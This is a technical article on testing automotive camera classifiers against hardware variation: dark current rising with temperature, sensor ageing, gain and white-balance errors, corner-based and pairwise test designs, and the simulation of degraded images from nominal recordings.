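# Testing automotive image classifiers against temperature, ageing and other hardware variation

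## How heat, age and camera settings change what a classifier sees

An automotive image classifier is a program that names what a picture from a car's camera shows, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian. Developers fit the program to a large set of example images, then measure its accuracy on more images of the same kind. Most of these images come from cameras in good working order. The *nominal condition* is the normal state of the hardware, with a new sensor at room temperature and correct colour settings. *Hardware variation* is any departure from that state caused by manufacture, temperature, age or settings, and it affects the chip that runs the classifier as well as the camera. To test a classifier against hardware variation, engineers either produce the images that a hot, old or badly set camera would deliver, or run the classifier on a processor in a similar condition, and count the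 errors.

### From the lens to the processor

Light from the road passes through a lens and a mosaic of red, green and blue filters to the image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels. In each pixel, a photodiode converts a share of the arriving photons into electrons and stores them during the exposure, which lasts some milliseconds. Transistors in the pixel convert the charge into a voltage, an amplifier multiplies the voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into a number. The image signal processor (ISP) turns these numbers into a colour picture for the classifier. It fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, balances the colours, reduces noise and sharpens edges.

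Heat affects almost every stage, but to very different degrees. Its largest effect is on *dark current*, the charge a pixel collects without light. In *Reduction in Dark Current in Photodiodes*, Ülkü, Potztal and colleagues (2026) trace it to several sources, including electrons that heat frees in the bulk of the silicon, at flaws in the crystal and at its surfaces.

The photodiode's response to light changes much less. Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation*, measured it on a sensor that their employer, ON Semiconductor, designed to work from −40 to +125 °C. Its sensitivity to visible light rose by only a few per cent between room temperature and 120 °C. The rise was greatest for red and smallest for blue, which gave pictures a slight tint. The gain of the pixel's transistors fell with heat. Abarca and Theuwissen (2023),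 in *A CMOS Image Sensor Dark Current Compensation Using In-Pixel Temperature Sensors*, found a similar drift in their test chip's amplifier, about 1% over a 70 °C range.

*Sensor sensitivity* is how strongly the camera's output responds to a given amount of light. It depends on the pixel and on the amplifier's gain, which photographers call the ISO setting. The camera normally adjusts sensitivity automatically. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dealing With Noise In Image Sensors*, an undated trade article that draws on suppliers' engineers, many ISPs detect a sudden change from bright to dim light and reset the sensor for the frames that follow. *White balance* is applied later, inside the ISP, which scales the red, green and blue channels so that a grey object looks grey under the light of the scene. A wrong setting tints the whole picture, while a correct one can hide a fault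 earlier in the chain. For example, Oh and colleagues expect automatic white balance, together with colour correction adjusted for temperature, to remove the tint of their hot sensor.

*Ageing* is the slow and lasting change of a device in use. Old sensors accumulate defective pixels, and old processors have slower transistors.

The processor can also disturb the camera. Some manufacturers now stack processing circuits directly beneath the sensor to save energy, and these circuits warm the pixels. Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues (2020), in *Stagioni*, modelled such a stack and calculated that switching off a 2.5-watt processor cools the sensor by roughly 13 °C within 20 milliseconds. The sensor's temperature can therefore change appreciably from one frame to the next as the processor's activity changes. Electrical noise on the supply lines can also disturb the camera. Gilroy, O'Dwyer and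 Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, covered the lenses of two sensor models, fed noise of known frequencies into their power supply and looked for it in the images. The two models were vulnerable at different frequencies. They argue that in practical automotive cameras the dominant noise often comes from the surrounding circuitry rather than the sensor.

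### Noise in a single pixel

Engineers usually describe a pixel with a short model. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, sets it out in the standard by which camera makers measure their products. Suppose that during one exposure a pixel collects on average S electrons from light and D electrons from dark current, where D is the dark current multiplied by the exposure time. Photons arrive at random, so the count of signal electrons fluctuates from frame to frame, and the laws of chance make its variance equal to its mean, S. This is photon noise. The dark electrons fluctuate in the same way, with variance D. The transistors and the amplifier add a further random error, the read noise, with a standard deviation of R electrons. The gain K then converts electrons into digital numbers:

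mean output = K × (S + D)

noise = K × √(S + D + R²)

signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + D + R²)

The full model has one more small term, for the rounding error of the digital converter.

K cancels out of the last line. Turning up the gain brightens a dark picture but also amplifies all the noise that has accumulated before the amplifier, according to lecture notes from the University of Rochester. Gain helps only against errors that enter after it, including rounding, and it lowers the light level at which a pixel is full. In *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor*, Lizzana, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested a 46-megapixel sensor for use in astronomy. In its low-gain mode, one digital step stands for about 13 electrons, and reading and rounding together add 12 electrons of noise. The manufacturer gives a read noise of 1.5 electrons for the high-gain mode, but in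 that mode a pixel is full at 5,000 electrons instead of 50,000, so bright parts of the scene turn white much sooner.

Temperature enters the model through D. The customary rule is that dark current doubles with every rise of several degrees:

dark current at T = dark current at T₀ × 2^((T − T₀) / T_d)

Here T₀ is a reference temperature and T_d is the temperature rise that doubles the dark current. If T_d is 7 °C and a sensor warms from 25 to 95 °C, as it might behind a windscreen in the sun with its own electronics running, the dark current doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024. In a 20-millisecond exposure, a pixel with a dark current of 5 electrons per second at 25 °C collects 0.1 dark electrons at that temperature and about 102 at 95 °C. With a signal of 100 electrons and a read noise of 3, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 100 / √109.1, or about 9.6, at 25 °C to 100 / √211.4,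 or about 6.9, at 95 °C.

Heat is mainly a problem at night and in shadow. In a dark patch that yields 20 electrons, it cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by more than half, from 3.7 to 1.7, while in a bright patch that yields 5,000 electrons the ratio only falls from 71 to 70.

The 7 °C figure needs checking because the result is very sensitive to it. Abarca and Theuwissen give a range of about 5 to 10 °C, and *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation (2021)* reports a measured 8.3 °C for a satellite sensor. The table repeats the example, with its 100-electron signal, for several intervals.

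| Dark current doubles every | Increase from 25 to 95 °C | Dark electrons in 20 ms | Signal-to-noise ratio at 95 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 16,384 times | 1,638 | 2.4 |
| 7 °C | 1,024 times | 102 | 6.9 |
| 8.3 °C | 346 times | 35 | 8.3 |
| 10 °C | 128 times | 13 | 9.1 |

The spread has a physical cause. According to Ülkü and colleagues, dark current that arises at flaws in the crystal grows in proportion to the number of electrons that heat frees in pure silicon, while current that diffuses in from the surrounding material grows with the square of that number. With standard values for silicon, the number rises roughly 125-fold between 25 and 95 °C, so the first kind of current doubles about every 10 °C over this range and the second about every 5 °C. A real pixel has both. On Abarca and Theuwissen's chip, dark current rose from 15 electrons per second at 0 °C to 248 at 50 °C, doubling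 about every 12 °C, but the curve they fitted to the hotter readings doubles about every 6 °C. EMVA included the doubling formula in earlier versions of its standard but dropped it in 2021, saying that many modern sensors no longer follow such a simple curve. Seven degrees is a reasonable middle value for an estimate, but a test of a particular camera should use that sensor's measured curve.

The starting value of 5 electrons per second is also plausible. Lizzana and colleagues measured 35 electrons per second at 35 °C in pixels 4.4 micrometres wide. Adjusting that rate to 25 °C, assuming it doubles every 7 °C, and scaling it by area to the 3-micrometre pixels of Oh and colleagues gives about 6 electrons per second.

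The model understates the effect of heat in two ways. It treats all pixels as equal, but some have far more dark current than others, which adds a fixed speckle to the picture. In Oh and colleagues' pixels, the speckle from one charge-storage node was much larger above 80 °C than the random noise of that node's dark current. The model also leaves out the rise in the average reading caused by dark electrons, from 100 electrons to 202 in the example, which turns black areas grey. Cameras correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the dark signal, but the subtraction is imperfect and cannot remove the random part. When Abarca and Theuwissen tried it at 50 °C with a one-second exposure, the typical dark signal fell from 300 electrons to 50 and the spread between pixels fell from 40 to 15.

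The model also covers only the raw pixel values. It assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but the ISP correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels when it fills in colours, smooths and sharpens. This can turn fine grain into soft blotches or false edges. A simulation that adds independent noise to a finished picture leaves out this effect.

### Neural classifiers and cascade detectors

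A degraded picture can affect a neural image classifier and a cascade detector differently. A neural classifier passes the picture through many successive layers of small filters, and the last layer gives a score for every class. Training adjusts all the filter weights together, often millions of them, until the scores match the labels on the example images. A cascade detector, an older design, slides a window across the picture at many sizes and runs a series of quick tests on each window. The tests use simple features of a type the designer chose in advance, such as the difference in brightness between two neighbouring rectangles. The detector rejects a window as soon as it fails one test, and reports an object wherever a window passes them all. Training a cascade only picks the features and sets the thresholds. The neural classifier gives a label to every picture it receives, so its typical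 error is a wrong label. The cascade checks many thousands of windows per picture for one kind of object, and its errors are failing to report an object that is there (a *miss*) and reporting one that is not (a *false positive*).

Training on nominal images fits a classifier's weights and thresholds to nominal brightness, colour and noise. It does not constrain how the classifier responds to other conditions, although the response may still be correct. Averaging a block of ten by ten pixels cuts independent noise to a tenth, and an even rise in the dark level cancels when the detector subtracts one rectangle from another. Many cascades work on grey images, which weakens the effect of a wrong white balance, while a neural classifier with three colour channels receives the whole shift. However, a neural classifier can learn to tolerate noise if its training images contain some, and a cascade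 has far fewer adjustable parts with which to do so. A result for one type of classifier is therefore weak evidence about the other.

It is unclear how much sensor noise matters to a classifier. According to the article on sensor noise in Semiconductor Engineering, driver assistance tolerates more noise than a consumer camera does, because the system only has to decide whether to brake and developers train it on lower-resolution pictures. Andreas Suess of the sensor maker OmniVision, quoted in the article, is more cautious. He says that people can often make out objects at very low signal-to-noise ratios, but that for a computer, developers have to find the acceptable level by measuring how the application's error rates change with noise. His position is safer because a pixel's signal-to-noise ratio does not determine a classifier's accuracy.

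### Two meanings of "corner case"

Temperature, age, gain and colour settings vary at the same time, and chip designers have long had a method for handling such combinations. Transistors differ between production runs, and the finished chip has to work over a range of supply voltages and temperatures. Designers therefore simulate a circuit with process, voltage and temperature at the limits of their allowed ranges, and call each combination a *corner*. UT Dallas' *Analog Circuits Design Automation* lists five process corners, each named for the speeds of the two transistor types on a chip: typical-typical, which is not really a corner but is counted as one, fast-fast, slow-slow, fast-slow and slow-fast. Combining these five with three voltages and three temperatures gives 45 combinations, and VLSIDA's *Multi-corner timing analysis* puts the number for modern designs at dozens or hundreds.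 Designers need both the fast and slow extremes because a signal that arrives too early can disrupt a circuit as much as one that arrives too late.

The method assumes that extreme conditions cause the worst behaviour, so a set of corners will catch it, as *machine learning based pvt space coverage and worst case exploration* explains. This assumption mostly holds for purely digital circuits and is less safe for analogue ones. However, João Geada of the software company ANSYS points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Challenge Of Defining Worst Case* that cooling a chip speeds it up at some temperatures and slows it down at others, so the slowest point can lie in the middle of the range. Testers also hold the whole chip at one temperature, whereas in use a hot part may be exchanging signals with a cold one. In the pixel model, camera noise is indeed worst at the hottest end of the range.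 White balance is different, because its correct value lies inside the range and an error in either direction does harm. Only tests can show whether a classifier's accuracy falls steadily on the way to a corner.

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of circuit-level non-idealities on vision-based autonomous driving systems*, applied the idea to driving. They set out to validate vision systems over "different circuit corners", with conditions that included temperature and ageing. In this line of work, a *corner case* is a test input produced at a corner, such as an ordinary stop sign as a camera at 95 °C would record it.

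Machine-learning researchers mostly use "corner case" for any rare or difficult input on which a model is likely to fail, such as an overturned lorry or a pedestrian in fancy dress. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) criticise collecting such cases one by one and propose recognising them by how they relate to the distribution of the training data. This meaning overlaps with the hardware one when a hot camera produces pictures unlike any in the training set. But a classifier may correctly identify a stop sign photographed by a hot camera and still fail on an overturned lorry photographed by a camera in perfect condition. An engineer can list the hardware corners before anyone has trained a classifier, whereas a machine-learning corner case depends on the model and its data, and can stop being one after retraining.

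## Choosing which hardware conditions to test and how to combine them

Before testing a classifier at hardware corners, engineers have to decide which conditions to vary, how far, and in which combinations. They do most of this by analysis, before taking or simulating any test images. Analysis alone cannot show that a classifier fails, but any condition the engineers overlook will be missing from every later test.

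### Listing the noise factors

Reliability engineers commonly use a parameter diagram to choose which conditions to test. They draw the system as a box with an ideal output and list everything that could make the actual output differ from it. They call these disturbances *noise factors*, a term much broader than pixel noise that includes, for example, a scratched lens. The diagram groups them under five headings: piece-to-piece variation from manufacture, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems in the car.

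*A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020) first applied the diagram to LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. It listed 16 factors and marked which of the scanner's readings each one disturbs, such as the strength of the returning light or its time of flight. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) did the same for cameras, listing 30 factors and assessing each one's effect on four outputs: pixel intensity, pixel position, frame rate and dropped frames. A tester can use this mapping to decide what to change in an image. For instance, dark current alters pixel intensities, while a loose mounting shifts pixel positions.

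The number 30 reflects the experience of the people who drew up the list, and other experts would group the same physical effects differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by root cause. It treats a white balance error as a calibration fault and lists heat under two headings, because heat can deform the hardware and make the calibration drift. Researchers who start from events on the road pay less attention to hardware. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) uses six levels of corner case, and its hardware level for cameras has two examples, a dead pixel and a broken lens. Measurements can correct such lists. TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026) describes a British programme that ran from 2023 to 2025 and used laboratories, field work and proving grounds to identify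 the noise factors of cameras, radar and LiDAR.

### From a list to a coverage figure

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose turning the camera list into requirements that a tester can check one by one. They first keep the factors that change pixel intensity or position, because only delaying or dropping frames leaves the content of each picture intact. Their table has 22 factors, each with two or three states. For example, extreme temperature can be normal, low or high, and the ageing of electronics can be normal or high. Sensor experts and safety assessors are supposed to choose the states and note which factors occur together, but the expert input in this position paper is only illustrative.

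The states are next combined into a grid. The environment heading has three factors: temperature (three states), low illumination (two) and sensor saturation (two). Their grid has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rows, one of which covers a hot camera in a dark scene. Each row is then attached as a condition to a performance requirement. In the paper's example, the detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 metres ahead under all the conditions in a given row.

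Coverage is the share of rows for which the tester has run at least one test. A set of test images with examples of 9 of the 12 environment rows has 75% coverage. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also recommends counting how often each situation has occurred, since a row with one image would otherwise count as much as a row with a thousand. Coverage doesn't measure whether the classifier passed, and it gives rare and common situations equal weight. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) addresses the weighting problem for industrial vehicles by combining the grid with data on how likely the system is to behave in each way.

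Shahbeigi and colleagues combine states only within each heading. Their five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total, whereas combining the rows of all five would give about 80 million. Keeping the headings separate seriously limits hardware testing, because temperature belongs to the environment, the ageing of electronics to change over time, and variation in dark current to manufacture. No row in any grid describes a hot, old sensor. Sensor sensitivity is not on the list, and the only entry that could include white balance is a general one for faults in the ISP. A tester interested in these conditions needs a separate grid that combines states from different headings. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical conditions to future work, and they have not tested a classifier.

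### How hot, and for how long

Testing requires numerical values for states such as "high". For temperature, the obvious source is AEC-Q100, the qualification standard for automotive chips. *What is AEC-Q100 Qualification Standard?* (everything PE, 2024) lists it at revision J. The standard grades chips by the ambient temperature range in which they must operate, and a NASA presentation gives the ranges below. The last column applies the previous section's rule of thumb, that dark current doubles every 7 °C, to each range's upper limit.

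| Grade | Ambient temperature | Dark current at the upper limit, relative to grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −40 to +85 °C | 1 |
| 2 | −40 to +105 °C | about 7 |
| 1 | −40 to +125 °C | about 50 |
| 0 | −40 to +150 °C | about 600 |

The choice of temperature grade can therefore change the severity of a noise test far more than most details of the camera model. The temperature ranges refer to the air around the chip, and the pixels of a working sensor are hotter than that air.

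A part's *mission profile* specifies how long it spends at each temperature, which its grade does not. ZVEI's *Handbook for Robustness Validation of Semiconductor Devices in Automotive Applications* (2015) defines a mission profile as the conditions of use for a component in its intended application. IEC (2023), the international standards body for electrical technology, has since published a guideline on mission profiles, IEC 63287-2. Monolithic Power Systems (2020), a chip maker, quotes an example from revision H of AEC-Q100 in which the car operates for 12,000 hours over 15 years, about 9% of its life, with the silicon at an average of 87 °C.

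Nobody can wait 15 years for a test result, so manufacturers age chips faster by heating them. They convert the hours with the Arrhenius formula, which describes how heat speeds up many forms of wear:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

Both temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which sets how sensitive the wear is to heat. With a commonly used value of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the silicon from 87 to 125 °C speeds up ageing 8.6 times, so the 12,000 hours of driving equal about 1,390 hours at 125 °C. The standard test is somewhat shorter, running 231 chips for 1,000 hours. NXP's *product qualification* page gives 2,000 hours at a silicon temperature of 150 °C as its more demanding test for grade 1 parts with a 15-year life. Microchip's *Definition of Terms* allows the automotive version of one product line 5,733 hours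 at 125 °C and 1.15 volts, but only 37% of that at 1.25 volts.

Engineers can use these figures to justify their definition of "end of life" when preparing an aged device. But the figures describe wear in transistors and wiring, and defective pixels may accumulate at a different rate, so a camera test needs ageing data from the sensor itself.

Mission profiles also depend on how people use cars, and that is changing. Ray Notarantonio of the chip maker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that no profile has a car spending half its life at its maximum temperature, but that autonomous driving will change the profiles because cars will be active more often and running AI. A robotaxi in continuous service would use up the 12,000 hours in 500 days. The same article reports that a dark car's cabin in Phoenix, Arizona, can approach 93 °C during a heatwave. Steve Pateras of the design-software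 company Synopsys estimates that one year in such heat reduces a chip's expected life from 30 years to 26.

ZVEI recommends testing chips until they fail, because a chip that passes at its limit may be very close to failure. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. If a classifier's accuracy is acceptable at 105 °C, engineers can find its margin by raising the simulated temperature until the accuracy is no longer acceptable. A classifier that fails at 108 °C has much less margin than one that fails at 140 °C, although both pass at 105 °C. Safety standards and acceptance limits govern the separate decision of how much accuracy is enough.

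### Combining the levels

Suppose an engineer chooses four factors with three levels each: temperature (−40, 25 or 105 °C), ageing (new, halfway through service life or at the end of it), sensor sensitivity (low, medium or high) and white balance (correct, too blue or too red). Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 tests, or 2⁴ = 16 if the engineer uses only the two extremes of each factor. Varying one factor at a time takes 9 tests, one with every factor at its nominal level and two more per factor to cover its other levels.

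These designs differ in the interactions they can reveal. If a classifier copes with heat and with high sensitivity separately but fails when they coincide, only a test that combines them will show it. The four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, which makes 54 in total. Varying one factor at a time covers 30 of them, since at least one factor in every pair stays at its nominal level. A pairwise design covers all 54 in the same nine tests:

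| Test | Temperature | Ageing | Sensitivity | White balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 25 °C | new | low | correct |
| 2 | 25 °C | half-life | high | too red |
| 3 | 25 °C | end of life | medium | too blue |
| 4 | −40 °C | new | high | too blue |
| 5 | −40 °C | half-life | medium | correct |
| 6 | −40 °C | end of life | low | too red |
| 7 | 105 °C | new | medium | too red |
| 8 | 105 °C | half-life | low | too blue |
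| 9 | 105 °C | end of life | high | correct |

Any two columns contain each of their nine possible pairs of levels exactly once. The 108 combinations of three levels can be counted the same way.

| Design | Tests | Pairs covered, of 54 | Triples covered, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 81 | 54 | 108 |
| Extremes only | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| One factor at a time | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Pairwise | 9 | 54 | 36 |

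The extremes-only design covers pairs poorly because it omits all the middle levels, including the correct white balance. It would therefore never test a hot, old sensor with correct colours, which may well be the most common kind of degraded camera on the road.

The pairwise design misses two-thirds of the triples, although an engineer can choose which ones by assigning the levels carefully. The version above includes the hot, old sensor at high sensitivity in test 9, but adding a wrong white balance to that combination would take a tenth test. The results are also harder to interpret than when one factor varies at a time and the cause of each failure is obvious. If accuracy collapses in test 9, any of the three factors changed from the nominal condition could be responsible, alone or with another. A sensible procedure is to run the pairwise design first and then repeat any failing test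 with one factor at a time returned to its nominal level.

With simulated images, testing 81 conditions is usually practical, so there is little reason to test fewer. The smaller designs are useful when each test needs a real camera in a climate chamber or a device that has spent weeks in an oven, or when there are dozens of factors.

There is some evidence that interactions matter. Li and colleagues simulated two of their camera factors, obstruction of the lens and distortion by the windscreen, and tested neural networks on the images. The loss of performance from both factors together differed from the sum of the separate losses. Chan and colleagues had found something similar with LiDAR. They took a scan of a road, blocked 5 of the scanner's 32 lasers and added heavy rain of 7 millimetres an hour. With either disturbance alone, a program that groups nearby points could still pick out obstacles,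 but with both, most of the targets disappeared or became unrecognisable. Neither study included heat, ageing or sensitivity, and the LiDAR result comes from a single scan and a simple program. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier research had paid little attention to combined faults.

### Factors that influence each other

All four designs assume that a tester can vary each factor independently, but in a working camera some factors affect others. As *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) explains, in a dark scene the camera lengthens the exposure and raises the gain, and the resulting image has a low signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects, a trade-off that Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024) studied for driver assistance. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 centimetres during a 20-millisecond exposure and 56 centimetres during a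 40-millisecond exposure.

High gain makes the effects of heat visible. The pixel from the previous section has 102 dark electrons at 95 °C. In daylight, the camera might use one step of its 255-step brightness scale for every 20 electrons, so the dark electrons would raise a black area by 5 steps, with random noise of about half a step. If the camera increases the gain eightfold at night, the same electrons raise black by 41 steps, with noise of about 4 steps.

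Testers should therefore pair high gain with dark scenes. Applying it to a daylight scene would make the picture almost white, which would not happen in a camera with working automatic exposure, so the test would not show how the classifier performs in use.

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, offer a way to handle this dependence. They ask the engineer to draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from each factor to whatever it influences. In a simple graph for a camera, lighting influences exposure time, aperture and gain, and all four influence the image. For each factor V, they then estimate how much accuracy would change on average if someone set that factor to a new value in every image:

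effect of V = E[accuracy | do(V = b)] − E[accuracy | do(V = a)]

E stands for an average, and "do" means that the experimenter fixes the value of V and lets the other factors respond as specified in the graph. Simply comparing existing high-gain and low-gain photographs could mistake the effect of darkness for the effect of gain, because the high-gain ones are mostly of dark scenes. The graph shows which other factors to adjust for. Drenkow and colleagues train a statistical model that uses V and these factors to predict whether the classifier gets an image right. They then apply the model twice to every image's record, once with V set to a and once with V set to b, and average the differences.

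To check the estimates, they generated ten random graphs, each with five factors drawn from a set of ten image distortions such as blur, pixelation and several kinds of noise. For each graph, they made 50,000 distorted versions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, and ran three neural classifiers on them: ResNet50, ConvNext-B and Swin-B. To measure each factor's true effect, they produced new images with that factor fixed. Raising one factor from absent to its lowest severity lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. The estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average.

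Testing each distortion on its own was a poor guide to these effects. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered ResNet50's performance by 29.1 points alone but by only 7.0 and 12.4 in two of the graphs. Impulse noise alone harmed Swin-B more than pixelation alone did (10.8 points against 9.4), but in one graph pixelation did more harm (9.1 against 4.9). Combining distortions can also increase their effects. Shot noise (photon noise) lowered ConvNext-B's performance by 10.0 points alone and by 19.3 in a graph that also included loss of contrast, according to the full results in the 2024 preprint of *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*.

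The method tolerated errors in the graph. Deleting up to four arrows at random added less than half a point to the average error, and adding extra arrows had almost no effect. Leaving out a factor altogether is a more worrying mistake, which this experiment did not test. If a fleet of cars records gain and exposure with every image but not the sensor's temperature, no adjustment can separate the effect of heat from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Drenkow and colleagues used only simulated data, because public image collections lack the necessary camera records. Their distortions did not include heat or ageing. Their results are good evidence that single-factor tests can mislead, but do not show which hardware conditions matter most to a car's classifier.

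### Whether to test every extreme at once

If accuracy falls steadily as each condition worsens, a classifier that passes with every condition at its limit will also pass in all milder combinations, so one test is enough. A failure is much less informative, because the combination may never occur in use. A manufacturer could needlessly spend money on cooling, or retrain the classifier and lose accuracy in ordinary conditions.

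Setting every factor to its limit also does not always produce the harshest combination. For example, a white balance that errs towards blue would partly cancel the reddish tint of Oh and colleagues' hot sensor.

Some combinations are physically impossible, such as a sunlit scene and maximum gain in a camera with working automatic exposure. But a hot sensor can have high gain, even though sensors are usually hottest in strong sunshine, when gain is low. For example, if a car that has stood in the sun all afternoon drives into an underground car park, the gain rises within a few frames while the camera takes minutes to cool.

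A chip's mission profile doesn't show how often this happens, because it lists the hours at each temperature but not the lighting. Suppose a car drives for 12,000 hours, with a hot sensor for 5% of them and high gain for 10%. If the two were independent, they would coincide for 60 hours. They would never coincide if heat occurred only by day and high gain only by night, and they would coincide for 600 hours if gain were high whenever the sensor was hot. Recording temperature and gain together on a few test cars would narrow this range considerably.

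Until such records exist, it is prudent to test the full set of extremes but report the results separately from those for combinations known to occur. The test takes little effort, and a pass is reassuring. After a failure, the engineer can move one factor at a time back towards its nominal level until the classifier recovers, then judge whether a real camera could reach the conditions where the classifier failed. Finding the rare device that performs worst requires a statistical search instead.

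## Simulating corners from models of the sensor's circuits

Once engineers have chosen which combinations to test, they need pictures of ordinary road scenes as a camera in each condition would record them. They can calculate these pictures from the recordings of a camera in its nominal condition, using equations for the sensor's circuits. The scene stays the same, so the labels stay valid. For example, a picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after engineers add the noise of a sensor at 95 °C.

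### Turning one camera's pictures into another's

In 2014, Hospach, Mueller and colleagues worked out part of this calculation in *Simulation and Evaluation of Sensor Characteristics in Vision Based Advanced Driver Assistance*. They converted recordings from one camera into the pictures a different camera would have taken, so that developers could test driver-assistance software while still choosing the hardware. They did not simulate heat.

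The conversion starts by working backwards from pixel values to light. Most cameras compress very dark and very bright tones, so a pixel value Z is not proportional to the light that reached the pixel. If light of intensity E falls on the pixel for a time t, then Z = f(E × t), where f is the camera's *response curve*. Hospach and colleagues measured f by photographing a scene at many exposure times, which let them recover the light:

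E = f⁻¹(Z) / t

They then photographed a set of colour patches with both cameras and looked for the factors that best turned the first camera's red, green and blue light values (R, G and B) into the second's. From a Bumblebee XB3, a stereo camera, to a Sony α37, a consumer camera, the result was:

new red = 0.29 R − 0.03 G − 0.06 B

new green = −0.07 R + 0.45 G − 0.12 B

new blue = −0.03 R − 0.05 G + 0.41 B

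Each new channel depends on all three old ones because the colour filters on a sensor overlap. If R, G and B are all 100, the new green is 26, but doubling the blue alone lowers it to 14. Rescaling each channel separately would leave out this effect. The last step applies the Sony's response curve to the new light values.

The right way to simulate a wrong white balance is also to convert the pixel values to light values, scale those, and convert back. On a typical curve, where pixel values follow the light raised to the power 1/2.2, making the blue light values 20% too high raises the blue pixel values by only about 9%. Multiplying the blue channel of a finished picture by 1.2 would therefore more than double the fault.

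Hospach and colleagues checked the colours by photographing 60 test patterns at three exposure times and comparing the real Sony values with the simulated ones. The average error was below 3 brightness levels in every channel, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 levels and a maximum of 23. The errors were largest in very dark and very bright areas. The calculation could not recover how much light had reached the Bumblebee's pixels where they had saturated.

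They then mounted the two cameras close together, recorded about 6,000 frames of German traffic signs and ran a sign recogniser on the frames. The recogniser searched grey images for circles and passed each one to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, rather than to a neural network. They had trained the support vector machine on Bumblebee images.

| Images | Correct recognitions | Mismatches |
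|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee, real | 244 | 55 |
| Sony, real | 113 | 47 |
| Sony, simulated from Bumblebee | 79 | 42 |

Changing the camera reduced recognitions by 131 in reality and by 165 in the simulation, so the simulation correctly predicted a heavy loss but overstated it by about a quarter. Hospach and colleagues blame noise, because the Bumblebee has a small, noisy sensor and the simulated Sony pictures inherited its noise. The cameras also differed in lens and resolution, so colour was not the only cause of the real loss. These results are a reason not to judge a simulation by its pixel errors. The simulated colours were off by only a few levels on average, but the simulated pictures produced 30% fewer recognitions than the real Sony pictures.

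Noise inherited from the source recording is a general problem, because noise is easy to add but hard to remove. In a later paper, *Functional Safety of Sensor Systems in a Virtual Driving Environment*, Hospach, Müller and Bringmann therefore ask for source recordings with little noise and a known exposure time and aperture. Their software passes these recordings through a chain of filters that each add one effect, such as rain or dust on the lens. They plot a detector's performance against two conditions at once and mark the lowest acceptable performance, to show where the detector stops being reliable. A filter for sensor temperature would fit into the same chain.

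### Adding heat to a recording

In 2017, Yu and colleagues extended this kind of simulation to temperature and circuit ageing. They argued that the design of a camera's low-level circuits could significantly affect a driving system and that developers were not accounting for this. Their method combines images recorded under nominal conditions with statistical models of the circuits to generate cases in which the system is likely to fail. *Efficient Statistical Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2019 book chapter by Yu, Shi and colleagues, presents the method again and adds a faster way to estimate very rare failures. It draws on earlier work on colour processing, cosmic-ray damage and the growth of defective pixels, and on BSIM4, a transistor model that chip designers use in circuit simulators.

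The engineer first undoes as much of the image signal processor's (ISP's) work as possible by inverting the response curve, dividing out the white balance and discarding the two colours that the ISP filled in at each pixel. The result estimates how many electrons each pixel collected. Noise reduction and sharpening are hard to reverse, so unprocessed sensor data are a much better starting point than finished pictures.

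The engineer next adds the effects of heat. A hot exposure is the nominal exposure plus extra dark electrons, whose number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. For the earlier example of a sensor at 95 °C, the engineer draws a number for each pixel from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 102 and adds it to the recorded electrons. These draws vary by about 10 electrons from pixel to pixel, which is the extra noise the model requires. The engineer does not add photon noise, because the recording already contains it and adding it again would make the test too harsh.

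To simulate a dark scene from a bright recording, the engineer has to add noise after scaling down the signal. Dividing a signal of 1,000 electrons by ten to imitate dusk also reduces its photon noise from 32 electrons to 3.2, whereas a real signal of 100 electrons has a noise of 10. The engineer therefore has to add random variation with a variance of 90. Otherwise the simulated image will have too little noise, and the test will overstate the classifier's performance.

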